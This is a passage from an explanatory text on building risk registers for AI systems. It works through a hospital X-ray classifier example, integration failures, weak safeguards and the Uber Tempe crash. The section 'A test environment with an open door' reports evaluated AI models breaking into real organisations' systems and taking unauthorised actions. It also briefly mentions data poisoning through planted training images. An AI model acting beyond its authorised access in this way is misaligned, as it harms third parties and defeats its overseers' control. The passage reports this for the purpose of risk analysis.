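| Rating | 80 missed, about 16 harmed a year | At most 6 more missed, about 1 harmed a year | No frequency; serious if it happens |
| Mitigation | Collect X-rays of untreated patients and retrain | Keep full precision or reset the threshold | Record the source of every image; have a radiologist reread a sample |
| Test | Count images without drains separately | Run the same images on both computers | Check whether screening finds marked false labels in a copy of the data |
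| Owner | Developer's data team | Developer's software team | Developer's security team |
| Article 15 | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |

The rating for C1 comes from the earlier calculation: 80 missed patients × 0.2 = 16. For C2, the developer expects scores to move by no more than 0.02, and six untreated patients a year score between 0.50 and 0.52. Even if all six dropped into the routine queue, the expected harm would be 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 patients. The C2 rating depends on the 0.02 figure, so the team should treat it as provisional until somebody compares the two computers.

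C3 has no comparable number. The developer buys images from two outside suppliers and has never checked them for planted ones. If the team entered a zero, the attack would rank last and nobody would check for it. A better entry would record who can add images, how the developer would notice a planted one, and how many patients a poisoned classifier could affect before the next test.

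## Contributors from connecting systems, suppliers and people

A classifier that relies on chest drains has a weakness in one part, which one team can repair, but other failures can happen when no part is broken. Scanners store an X-ray as a grid of numbers. On some machines a high number means white and on others black, and a label in the image file records which. Suppose the hospital buys a mobile scanner that uses the opposite convention from its other machines, and the formatting code ignores the label because it never mattered before. The classifier then receives a negative, in which trapped air looks white instead of black, and gives a low score. The scanner and the formatting code both meet their specifications, and the classifier works as well as ever on normal images.

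An engineer could call the ignored label a defect in the formatting code, but the developer's tests would not have revealed it because the sample images all used the old convention. Testing one part alone requires stand-ins for the parts it connects to, and testers usually build these from the same assumptions as the part itself.

A system integration failure is a breakdown in how connected parts, and the people responsible for them, work together. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, largely to two such failures: Boeing changed the aircraft's control software and put it into service without adequate review, and pilots lacked training to counter the resulting errors.

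### Where connections fail

Davis and colleagues sort connections by what they join:

- Between components of one AI system. Data passes to the model, the model's output passes to a user interface, and an auditor can often trace an error back along the sequence. In their example, the software that sends patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors. The inverted X-rays belong here.
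- Between a system and its environment, including the people who use it. Their example is how doctors work a diagnostic tool's recommendations into triage. Influence runs both ways here, so errors are harder to trace.
- Between two or more AI systems. In their example, a commercial language model summarises patient records and a second system uses the summaries to predict risk. The hospital would have a connection of this kind if a language model that reads referral notes and the X-ray classifier both fed the same worklist.

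The groups overlap, and which group a fault belongs in depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. With the developer's narrower boundary, the inverted images would fall under the environment, and the developer might conclude that they were the hospital's problem.

Davis and colleagues also list four integration faults from a 2020 aerospace case study by Winter. The hospital examples below are invented.

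| Aerospace fault | A hospital equivalent | Why separate tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sequencing | The worklist places each image once, on arrival, and the score comes 40 seconds later | The worklist's testers had the scores ready in advance |
| Safety margins that shrink when somebody adds or removes a part | A new fracture detector shares the classifier's computer, and scores arrive after the worklist has stopped waiting | Each detector is fast enough when it runs alone |
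| Improper indication: the right people do not learn of a fault | The classifier stops overnight and the urgent queue is empty, as on a quiet night | The worklist correctly displays an empty queue |
| Unanticipated outputs from unknown inputs, including people's reactions | Ward doctors notice that bedside X-rays rank low and telephone the radiologists, who fall behind on the urgent queue | Nobody telephones during a software test |

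A team can check each connection in its system diagram for the four faults. These are more specific than a heading such as "integration problems", and checking for them takes little effort because a chain of four parts has only three internal connections.

### How rarely audits examine connections

Aircraft makers have had dedicated integration audits since the 1960s. An independent auditor follows a traceable procedure tied to a standard and tests for each fault at the level where it occurs, which means testing the whole system for system-level faults. To find out whether AI audits are similar, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 that covered connections beyond the model.

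Even in these 58, the usual subjects dominate. Technical performance appears in 69.0% and robustness in 48.3%. Three qualities specific to integration are much rarer:

- Compatibility, in 10.3%, is whether the links between parts work together. An auditor might check that two programs expect the same software version.
- Completeness, in 8.6%, is whether a process has all the pieces it needs, or whether an audit covers all the settings in which people use the system.
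- Oversight, in 6.9%, is whether somebody clearly has the authority to decide at each connection, for instance to overrule a risk score.

These percentages correspond to six, five and four documents. Some audits also measured a model and reported the result as if it described a system. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of melanoma classifiers that stated a conclusion about systems but measured only how well the models classified images.

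The figures come from what authors write about audits, so they are weak evidence of how often companies test their connections. About two-thirds of the documents propose or outline an audit without applying an existing method. Davis and colleagues also left out ISO and IEEE standards, where engineers would first look for integration requirements, partly because they lacked access. They searched in November 2024, a month before ISO published its specification on AI safety in cars. The best-supported finding is that AI auditing has no common practice for integration, since the 58 documents use more than 28 approaches to assess 33 qualities.

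*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance among 791 measures that researchers had proposed for checking AI systems against ethical principles. Of these, 57.3% assess the model and 42.6% its output, with some measures counted under both. Davis and colleagues found that only 3% assess the full system. Most of these full-system measures track energy use or emissions, so as a group they provide little information about failures.

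The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent. Rismani and colleagues also studied principles such as fairness and privacy, so readers cannot infer from their percentages how researchers measure robustness. Their more useful finding for a risk register is that no paper in their collection had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. If a register lists "classifier accuracy 97%" beside "delayed treatment", somebody therefore still has to demonstrate that the two are connected.

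### Four steps at 98%

Suppose each of the hospital's four technical parts (the scanner, formatting code, classifier and worklist) works correctly for 98% of patients with an untreated collapsed lung. If the parts fail independently, all four work correctly for 0.98⁴ = 92.2% of these patients. The hospital would then miss about 16 of its 200 untreated patients a year, although it tolerates at most 10. To reach its 95% target, each part would have to work correctly for about 98.7% of these patients.

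Errors are often not independent, because some patients are difficult for every part. An X-ray of a very large patient, for example, may be both noisy and badly cropped. If all four parts fail on the same 2% of patients, the chain is right for 98%. If each part fails on different patients, the chain is right for 100 − (4 × 2) = 92%. As long as the four separate figures hold, the true result lies between these limits, and assuming independence gives an answer close to 92%. Overlapping errors improve the result here because every part has to work, but they make a backup less useful, since it helps only when it works on cases where the main system fails.

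The bigger danger is that the separate figures no longer apply once somebody connects the parts. The developer measured the classifier on well-prepared images, but the formatting code could meet its own specification and still pass on images that are slightly too dark. If the classifier finds only 70% of the collapsed lungs in those images, the chain would be right for 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.98 = 65.9% of patients, well below the supposed lower limit of 92% that a manager would get by multiplying the four test results.

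An annual average also doesn't show when errors happen. If the worklist's 2% error rate comes entirely from one network breakdown, the errors affect 400 of the hospital's 20,000 images, or about a week's work. The hospital has no working triage system that week, even though the average is the same as if the errors were spread over the year.

### People at the end of the chain

A radiologist may look less carefully at an X-ray marked "routine" than at the same image without a mark. The hospital therefore can't measure the radiologist and the system separately and combine the results, for the same reason it can't multiply the four test scores.

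Overtrust, or automation bias, is a bigger danger when a system has worked well for a long time, so improving a classifier can make a radiologist a worse check on it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology authority, suggests tracking how often people overrule a system and how quickly they approve its actions. If staff rarely overrule the system, they may be approving everything without thinking.

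It may also mean the system is good. Suppose radiologists change 1% of the rankings. They could be catching every mistake if 1% of the rankings are wrong, but if 4% are wrong, they are missing at least three-quarters of them. The hospital can tell these cases apart only if it knows the true error rate, for example from having a second radiologist read a random sample without seeing the rankings.

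Asking staff whether they trust the system is easier, but the hospital learns less from it. About 17% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected rely on self-reports, and the researchers found it hard to determine which hazards these measures indicate. Other measures in their collection record behaviour, such as how far a person's decision threshold shifts when the system offers advice. In the hospital, that shift would be how much clearer a collapsed lung has to look before a radiologist reports it on an image marked "routine".

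People also have to work together to explain a failure. The review by Davis and colleagues includes an audit by a group that checks radiology software, in which a radiologist and a data scientist together go through every case the AI got wrong. At the hospital, the data scientist might notice that most misses come from one ward, and the radiologist might know that this ward X-rays its patients half sitting up. They would need both facts to explain the misses.

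Assigning responsibility is harder than arranging expertise. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents describe audits in which several roles share the work, and Davis and colleagues found that these documents often don't make clear who leads the audit or is accountable for its result. Responsibility for connections is especially likely to be unclear because each supplier can show that its own part met its specification. A register should therefore name one owner for every connection, even if that person has to ask two companies for the repair.

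### Depending on somebody else's model

Suppose a large AI company owns the language model that reads referral notes, and the developer rents it over the internet. The developer can test what the model does but does not control when the company changes it.

Even an improvement can cause trouble. Suppose the classifier places 7% of the hospital's images in the urgent queue and the language model adds another 2%. The total of 9% is within the 10% that radiologists can read within an hour. The AI company then releases a more cautious version of the model that catches more sick patients in the company's own tests. The new version adds 6% instead of 2%, which brings the urgent queue to 13%, or 2,600 images a year. The radiologists have time for 2,000, so at least 600 images wait longer than an hour, including some that show collapsed lungs and would have stayed near the front under the old version.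 If the AI company switched versions without telling the hospital, the hospital would notice only that its radiologists seemed slower.

Little research examines how changes of this kind spread. Davis and colleagues point to a 2025 paper by Hopkins and colleagues that represents AI supply chains as networks and measures how a model provider's change affects the systems built on its model. In the 58 audits, by contrast, model providers and the companies that use their models rarely worked together. One side examined the model and the other examined the product, so the longer queue would go unexplained.

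The supplier can also end the service. Davis and colleagues describe the case of Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that lost access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm could appeal only through an online form. The case rests on the firm's own public complaint, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cut-offs are. But it shows why a register needs separate entries for an outage and for withdrawn access. A hospital can wait out a two-hour outage, but after a withdrawal it has to move to another model and repeat all its tests of wording and thresholds.

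Missing documentation causes slower damage. The developer may want to know whether the training data included German referral notes with their many abbreviations, or which kinds of text the AI company found difficult. Without answers, it has to find the weak points by trial and error. Companies with large compliance departments have the same difficulty. In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, cited by Davis and colleagues, outside partners had supplied some of the training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

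The EU AI Act gives different duties to the provider of a general-purpose model and the company that builds a high-risk system on it. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, the model provider has transparency duties under Article 53. The company that builds the system is a "downstream provider" and has to meet Articles 9 to 15, including the robustness requirements in Article 15. It is responsible for the finished system's compliance even though another company trained the model. A company that does both has both sets of duties.

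This division requires the downstream provider to prove robustness, even though it knows less about the model than the model provider does. The division is defensible because only the downstream provider knows that the model will read referral notes in a hospital, but it works only if the model provider shares enough technical information. Using an open model removes the obstacle of commercial secrecy, but a developer who can download all of the model's parameters still can't tell from them how it will treat an unusual note. Davis and colleagues add that the Act leaves unclear how much a company may modify a model before it takes on further obligations.

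In the recruitment paper's example, one product depends on general-purpose models at several stages. They read CVs and job descriptions, and help to score applicants and draw up shortlists. If the first stage drops a job from somebody's CV, the scoring stage cannot restore it. If all the stages use the same supplier's model, the provider can no longer assume that an error at one stage will stand out at the next.

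Contracts can fill some of the gaps. IMDA advises companies to cover security, performance guarantees and data protection in their supplier agreements, and to ask for disclosures about what a product can do and how it handles data. If the supplier refuses, IMDA suggests choosing another product or narrowing the use. A hospital has less bargaining power than a bank or a government, so narrowing the use will often be the realistic choice. For example, the hospital could let the language model move images up the queue but never down.

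### Agents that use tools

An AI agent adds more connections because it acts through other software, called tools. Suppose the hospital gives a language model access to its calendar and ordering system to arrange follow-up scans. The model may use the wrong tool, or use the right one but enter the wrong patient number. The ordering system will carry out a well-formed request even if it makes no sense.

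Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026, separates what an agent can do from how freely it decides. An agent that can only read the calendar can't book a wrong appointment, however badly it reasons. An agent that can place orders but must follow a fixed procedure is easier to predict than one that plans its own steps. The framework also lists factors that make harm more severe, such as access to sensitive data and irreversible actions, and factors that make it more likely, such as complex tasks and exposure to untrusted web content. A team can use these as ratings in its register. Dayos, a software company in one of the framework's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. It let its agent handle the 60% that were minor and reversible, required an engineer's approval for 30%, and barred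 the agent from handling the remaining 10%.

Small errors grow when later steps build on them. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little. Errors can also come from outside the agent. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agents fill in security questionnaires, found that the agents gave inaccurate answers when its document store held several versions of the same policy, some of them expired. The company organised the documents by version and expiry date instead of trying to teach the agents to spot these problems.

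Several agents together can fail in ways that none of them does alone. In another of IMDA's examples, a customer service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each agent does its job, but the customer is promised a refund and then refused it. At the hospital, one agent might book early scans to shorten waiting times while another cancels scans that look like duplicates. IMDA warns that testing each agent individually cannot predict such behaviour. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of agents. Three agents form 3 pairs and ten form 45, and the order in which the agents act adds further combinations.

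When agents come from different vendors, each vendor will usually have tested its agent only with its own products. The drug company MSD therefore confines agents in purchased software to that software by default. This is less convenient, since an agent in the calendar program can't look up an order, but it removes connections that nobody has tested.

IBM's *Mitigation and maintenance risk for AI* (2025), an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, warns that the many components and dependencies of agent systems also make them difficult to keep up to date and correct, and that tracing the root cause of a failure becomes more costly. The entry gives no figures, but an agent that relies on five parts, each with an old and a new version, could be running any of 2⁵ = 32 combinations. An engineer investigating why a scan was booked for the wrong day has to know which combination was running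 at the time.

For this reason IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes require a review. In its case study of PwC Singapore, which uses three agents to draft parts of internal reports, the team that built the application watches for changes in the underlying model and manages the updates, so users don't have to notice them. The framework is voluntary and the companies wrote about their own products, so the case studies are more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence that the measures work.

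### A test environment with an open door

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed several incidents that began with a fault between a system and its environment. It had been testing whether its models could break into computers, using exercises with made-up companies and a hidden piece of information to retrieve, in environments built by a partner firm. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left access open. Models then broke into the systems of three real organisations. Neither firm knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs in July. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in an environment from the same partner.

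The danger came from combining the instructions with an environment that was not sealed. In a sealed environment the instructions would have been accurate, and even the unsealed one would have been harmless for a program that did not attack what it could reach. In aerospace terms, this was improper indication, because the models received a false description of their surroundings and no alarm alerted the staff. Anthropic says it would have helped to validate every route to the internet before the tests and to watch the logs while they ran.

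Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. It revised that view in September after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. In the most serious case, clearer signs that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the models as reckless and biased in how they read the evidence, but still believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. This is the company's own account, and it has engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

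A register should therefore hold two linked entries, one for the open connection and one for the models' behaviour. Closing the connection removes the immediate danger, but the model remains just as likely to act recklessly wherever it next has access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that supports this. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the same models internet access during its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions there even though nothing was misconfigured.

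### Three entries for connections

The hospital's entries for connections look like those for components, except that they name two sides.

| | I1: Inverted images | I2: Changed language model | I3: Silent stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Mobile scanner and formatting code use opposite grey conventions | AI company replaces the model without notice | Worklist shows an empty urgent queue when the classifier has stopped |
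| Connection | Scanner to formatting code | Language model to worklist | Classifier to worklist, and worklist to radiologist |
| Route to harm | Classifier reads negatives; patients go to the routine queue | More flags; urgent queue exceeds what radiologists can read | Nobody knows that images have no score; patients wait in the routine queue |
| Harm | Delayed treatment | Delayed treatment | Delayed treatment |
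| Rating | Up to 10 missed, about 2 harmed a year | At least 600 images a year over the one-hour limit; harm not yet estimated | About 1 missed, 0.2 harmed a year |
| Mitigation | Read the label in each image file | Fix the model version by contract; review changes before use | Show "no score" as a separate state |
| Test | Send a known image from every scanner through to the worklist | Run the same set of notes before and after each change | Switch the classifier off and see who notices |
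| Owner | Developer's integration engineer | Developer's product manager | Hospital's IT department |

I1 assumes that the mobile scanner takes the X-rays of 10 of the 200 untreated patients and that the classifier misses all of them. As before, one in five of them comes to harm. I3 assumes four unnoticed ten-hour stops a year. That is 40 of 8,760 hours, so the stops would affect 200 × 40 ÷ 8,760 = 0.9 untreated patients. For I2, the team knows how many images will be late but not how late, and a patient who waits 70 minutes is at much less risk than one who waits until evening.

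The hospital owns I3 although it wrote neither program. The classifier and the worklist come from different companies that have no contract with each other, and the hospital is the only party that can require both to change.

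## Missing and inadequate mitigations

The hospital's IT department sets up an alarm for the silent stop (entry I3) that texts the duty radiographer if the classifier produces no score for ten minutes. A year later that radiographer has changed jobs, and the messages go to a phone in a drawer that nobody checks. When the classifier next stops, patients wait as long as they did before there was an alarm.

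The faulty alarm did not cause the classifier to stop, but it is still a contributor because the consequences are worse than they would be with a working alarm. They may also be worse than with no alarm, since staff who believe the alarm works have less reason to check the worklist themselves.

A missing safeguard deserves an entry in the register if another entry's rating assumes it is in place, if a law or standard calls for it, or if it would interrupt a known route to harm at a reasonable cost. The hospital lacks a second radiology department to read every image in parallel, but that absence would not normally be considered a cause of failure, so it doesn't need an entry.

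### Five kinds of inadequate safeguard

A safeguard can fall short in at least five ways:

- Absent. Nobody checks whether incoming images have normal contrast, so the detector can age for months without anyone noticing.
- Badly designed. The developer adds a check on average brightness. It works exactly as specified, but an image can lose contrast without becoming lighter or darker on average, so washed-out images pass.
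- Failing for the same reason as the thing it guards. A second program looks for images that the classifier is likely to misjudge, but it gets them from the same formatting code. When that code cuts off the top of a tall patient's lungs, neither program receives the part that shows the collapse.
- Unable to act in time. A second radiologist rereads the routine images every evening and finds every missed lung, but by then some patients have waited eight hours.
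- Decayed since release. The developer set the monitor's limits for the old scanners. After the hospital buys a new one, the monitor rejects every fourth image, and a technician loosens the limits until the complaints stop.

A register that records only whether each safeguard exists will show that the contrast check is missing, but it won't show the other problems. Tests can miss those problems too. The evening radiologist would score 100% on a test that counted the mistakes found, and the monitor with the loosened limits passed all its tests on the day of release.

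### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables both a system and its backup. Such failures are the main reason two safeguards often protect less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

Suppose that after retraining, the classifier scores 2% of patients with an untreated collapsed lung too low. A monitor sends doubtful images straight to a radiologist, but it misses 10% of the classifier's failures. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to why the classifier failed, the classifier and the monitor both miss 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of these patients.

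Now suppose that 30% of the classifier's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as the badly cropped images. The monitor misses all of those and 10% of the rest:

- failures with a shared cause: 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.60%
- other failures: 0.02 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.14%

The total is 0.74%, nearly four times as high. That means 1.5 missed patients a year instead of 0.4 among the hospital's 200 untreated patients, and 148 instead of 40 for a developer with a hundred such customers.

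A better monitor would hardly help. Even if it missed only 1% of the other failures, 0.61% of patients would still have an undetected failure, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Reducing the proportion of failures that come from the shared cause from 30% to 10% would lower the total to 0.38% with the same monitor. The developer might achieve this by giving the monitor the raw image instead of the cropped one.

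The 30% is the hardest figure to obtain. At four failures a year, the hospital would need a long time to estimate it from its own records, so in practice a team has to list what the two programs share (input, training data, computer, software libraries, the person who maintains them) and then guess. Training data is easy to overlook, but a monitor trained on the same images as the classifier may treat the same unusual patients as normal.

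### The hierarchy of risk control in prEN 18228

In the sample from iTeh Standards, the risk control clause of the draft standard prEN 18228 has headings for the hierarchy of risk control, the implementation and verification of measures, residual risk, and completeness. *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), an article that the German electrotechnical association VDE published before the draft went out for comment, gives the hierarchy the same order as ISO 14971 for medical devices: inherently safe design, then protective measures, then user information and training.

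For the mobile scanner that sends inverted images (entry I1), a safer design would read each image's label and use it to convert the image to a single greyscale convention. A protective measure would detect inverted images and hold them back. The last resort would be to post a notice for radiographers to check the setting.

VDE says that Article 9 of the AI Act, which the standard supports, does not itself rank the measures. That reading is doubtful, because Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control the risks they cannot eliminate, and then to provide information and, where appropriate, training. The second duty applies only to risks that remain after the provider has tried the first.

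It is less clear what counts as inherently safe design for a learned model. Retraining the classifier on more X-rays of untreated patients changes the design, but the classifier can still fail without warning. A rule that the software may only move images up from their place in order of arrival goes further, because a low score then can't directly push a patient back. Patients can still be delayed when others move ahead of them, so the hospital also needs a maximum waiting time.

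The hierarchy ranks types of measure but doesn't show whether a particular measure works. Verification shows this only partly, because the draft defines it as confirming with objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled. The check on average brightness would pass verification because the mistake is in the requirement. The draft addresses the decay of controls more directly, since its process includes monitoring their effectiveness throughout the life cycle.

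### What defeats the usual safeguards

Besides the redundancy, fail-safe plans and feedback-loop controls in Article 15(4), developers commonly rely on input monitors and human review.

Redundancy means having a second way to do the same job. How well it works depends on whether both ways can fail from the same cause, and on the rule for handling disagreements. Suppose two independent classifiers each find 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flag 5% of other images. If a flag from either one is enough, together they find 99% of collapsed lungs but wrongly flag 9.75% of other images, and those false alarms alone almost fill the urgent queue. If both have to agree, they wrongly flag only 0.25% of other images but find only 81% of collapsed lungs, fewer than one classifier alone. A standby that nobody uses may also have stopped working months before anyone needs it.

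A fail-safe stop requires a safe state to stop in. A robot arm usually has one, but a triage system does not, because patients keep arriving. The hospital takes about 55 chest X-rays a day, and its radiologists can read only five or six of them within the hour. If the system stops and leaves every X-ray to them, most patients will wait more than an hour. The hospital can accept these delays for an hour or two, but for a whole day it needs extra radiologists or another way to pick out urgent cases. Stopping too often also tempts staff to switch the mechanism off.

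Input monitors have to balance misses against false alarms. The monitor in the earlier calculation catches at most 3.6 of the four patients a year whom the classifier misses. If it also flags 5% of all images, it produces about 1,000 alarms a year, or roughly 280 for each patient it helps. That is only three a day, but staff will learn that the alarms almost never matter. The monitor can also overfill the urgent queue, as the changed language model did (entry I2), and delay some patients whom the classifier ranked correctly.

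Human review is less effective when mistakes are rare. With 93% of images in the routine queue and four missed patients a year, a reviewer would find one mistake in about 4,650 images. Few people can stay alert for something that appears once every three months. The reviewer also needs enough time to act and the authority to change the ranking.

The hospital could control a feedback loop by having radiologists label a random sample of images without seeing the classifier's scores, and the developer could use these labels in retraining. A small sample would contain too few missed cases for this to work. Only 1% of the images show an untreated collapsed lung, so a sample of 500 contains about five. If the classifier has started to miss one in five of these cases, the sample will contain one missed case on average, and often none. Finding ten missed cases would take about 5,000 images, a quarter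 of the year's total. Following up patients whom doctors later diagnose with a collapsed lung would be cheaper, but would leave out those who recover without a diagnosis.

### Cause or residual risk

A team can list a weak safeguard as a cause, or record its effect only in the residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation. OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, takes the first approach, and most product-safety standards are closer to the second. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes an approach between the two, in which the team identifies controls at the same stage as risk sources, events and consequences.

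Recording only the residual risk keeps the arithmetic simple but omits the safeguard. A reader who sees only "0.1 patients harmed a year" can't tell that the figure depends on a text message reaching the right phone, so when the radiographer leaves, nobody knows which figures to change.

Listing a missing safeguard as a cause makes the gap visible but can count the same harm twice. Suppose a classifier without a monitor misses four patients a year and one in five of them is harmed, an average of 0.8 patients a year. A working monitor that shared none of the classifier's failures would prevent 90% of this harm, or 0.72 patients a year. If the team rates "classifier misses" at 0.8 and "no monitor" at 0.72, the register's total is 1.52 harmed patients a year, although the expected number is only 0.8.

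The opposite mistake is to take credit for a safeguard too early. A team that has ordered the monitor may already write 0.08 in the residual column, but the figure is still 0.8 until somebody has installed and checked it. Measures that reduce only the company's losses, such as insurance, do not lower the figure either. *Open Problems* does not count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation.

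Linked safeguard entries without a harm rating of their own avoid both the hiding and the double counting. The hospital's register might contain these three:

| | M1: No contrast check | M2: Monitor after the formatting code | M3: Dead alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Absent | Fails for the same reason as the classifier | Decayed |
| Entries that rely on it | Ageing detector | Cropped images of tall patients | I3 (silent stop) |
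| Own harm rating | None | None | None |
| Effect on the linked entries | Drift continues until somebody notices missed lungs | 0.74% of untreated patients get past both programs, instead of 0.2% | I3 returns to 0.2 patients harmed a year |
| Repair | Add a check on contrast | Give the monitor the raw image | Send the alarm to a staffed desk |
| Test | Send in artificially flattened images | Send the same cropped images to both programs | Switch the classifier off and see who gets the message |
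| Owner | Developer's software team | Developer's software team | Hospital's IT department |

### Two checklists for finding gaps

A team needs a way to notice safeguards it never thought of. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 types of gap in how companies meet the AI Act, grouped under accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight. The researchers work at Amadeus, a travel technology company, and built the list for software that reads compliance questionnaires and suggests remedies. The six robustness gaps serve below as a checklist for the X-ray system.

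| Gap | What is missing | The X-ray system |
|---|---|---|
| R-G1 | Formal definitions of robustness properties | The hospital has a 95% target, but no limit on how far a score may move when a patient shifts slightly |
| R-G2 | Adversarial testing | Nobody has checked the training data for planted images (C3) |
| R-G3 | Calibrated measures of uncertainty | Nobody compares the scores with later diagnoses |
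| R-G4 | Action on known sources of bias | Bedside patients get worse results, and no one has planned a remedy |
| R-G5 | Continuous monitoring for drift | The detector aged unnoticed (M1) |
| R-G6 | Redundancy, fail-safe, rollback or graceful degradation | There is no fallback when the classifier stops (I3) |

Under robustness, only R-G5 and R-G6 concern safeguards that operate during use. Relevant gaps also appear under other headings. A-G4, under accuracy, is the absence of live monitoring in a system that the company tested thoroughly before release. H-G3, under human oversight, applies when people cannot disregard, override and reverse the system's output in the time available. H-G3 is the only one of the 20 types that clearly covers a safeguard acting too late, and none covers a monitor that fails together with the model.

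Driouich and colleagues tested the software on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had marked 37 gaps. The software found 86.5% of these gaps, and 80% of the gaps it reported were correct. This is good evidence that the list helps sort written answers, but the sample is small and contains no example of R-G6. The test also can't show whether a safeguard works, because the software reads what companies write about their systems. For example, the hospital could truthfully answer that it had an alarm for classifier failures even with the phone in the drawer.

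The method for ranking remedies also fits poorly with the hierarchy of risk control. It deducts at most 0.06, from a maximum score of 0.80, for remedies that take more effort. Redesigning or retraining the system counts as high effort, and updating documents counts as low effort. The formula therefore slightly favours the measures that prEN 18228 puts last.

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, offer a much broader list. They collected 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted nearly all of them into four categories with 23 subcategories:

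| Category | Measures | Examples of subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125), safety decision frameworks (31) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38), infrastructure security (32) |
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127), monitoring after release (50), staged deployment (8) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44), incident reporting (30) |

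The subcategories are useful for suggesting mitigations. "Staged deployment", for instance, might lead the hospital to try each new version on one ward first. But redundancy has no subcategory, and most of the documents concern the most capable general-purpose models, so the list may leave out measures that matter for a hospital or a factory.

The counts show what the documents propose. Saeri and colleagues note that a frequently proposed measure is not necessarily important or widely used. Many of the measures aren't linked to a specific risk, and the taxonomy does not assess effectiveness, cost or how measures affect each other. For example, a company with a measure under all 23 headings could still lose several of them to one faulty update, which would be a common-cause failure.

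### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software, and one human operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019):

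- 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected the woman and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next four seconds, the classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other". At each change the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path.
- At 1.2 seconds, it recognised that a collision was imminent and suppressed braking for one second.
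- At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually.
- At 0.02 seconds, the operator took the wheel. The car was travelling at 39 mph.

Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent violent braking after false alarms. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. The software also would not brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision it could no longer avoid.

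Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved the woman. The software could increase its braking only gradually, and a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. If the braking had increased as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash, with the same maximum force, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulation, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the others. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the same model also avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it. Uber had disabled the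 system because its radars and the Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and added such a rule.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the overtrust that grows when a system rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its cars, after a tablet made it easier to take notes during the drive.

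Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations acted as safety manager without experience in safety management. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras. The company had trained operators to expect pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks but had not designed the software to account for them.

| Contributor | Component | Integration | Mitigation |
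|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable classification | Software never recognised a pedestrian | Each new label erased the positions needed to predict her path | No |
| Delayed braking logic | Software followed a poor rule | It relied on an operator it had not alerted | Badly designed; too late |
| Disabled factory braking | No | Radars used the same frequencies; brakes had no priority rule | Absent |
| Inattentive operator | No | Reliable automation encouraged inattention | Too late; decayed after Uber removed the second operator |
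| Weak safety management | No | No | Oversight largely absent |

Four of the five contributors fit more than one class. The disabled factory braking belongs under integration, with "absent safeguard" as a label, because the earliest cause that someone could have acted on was the conflict between the two systems. A team that filed it only under mitigations might have recommended switching the factory braking back on, which would have restored the conflict. The delayed braking logic belongs under mitigations because its purpose was to handle emergencies, even though the fix was a software change.

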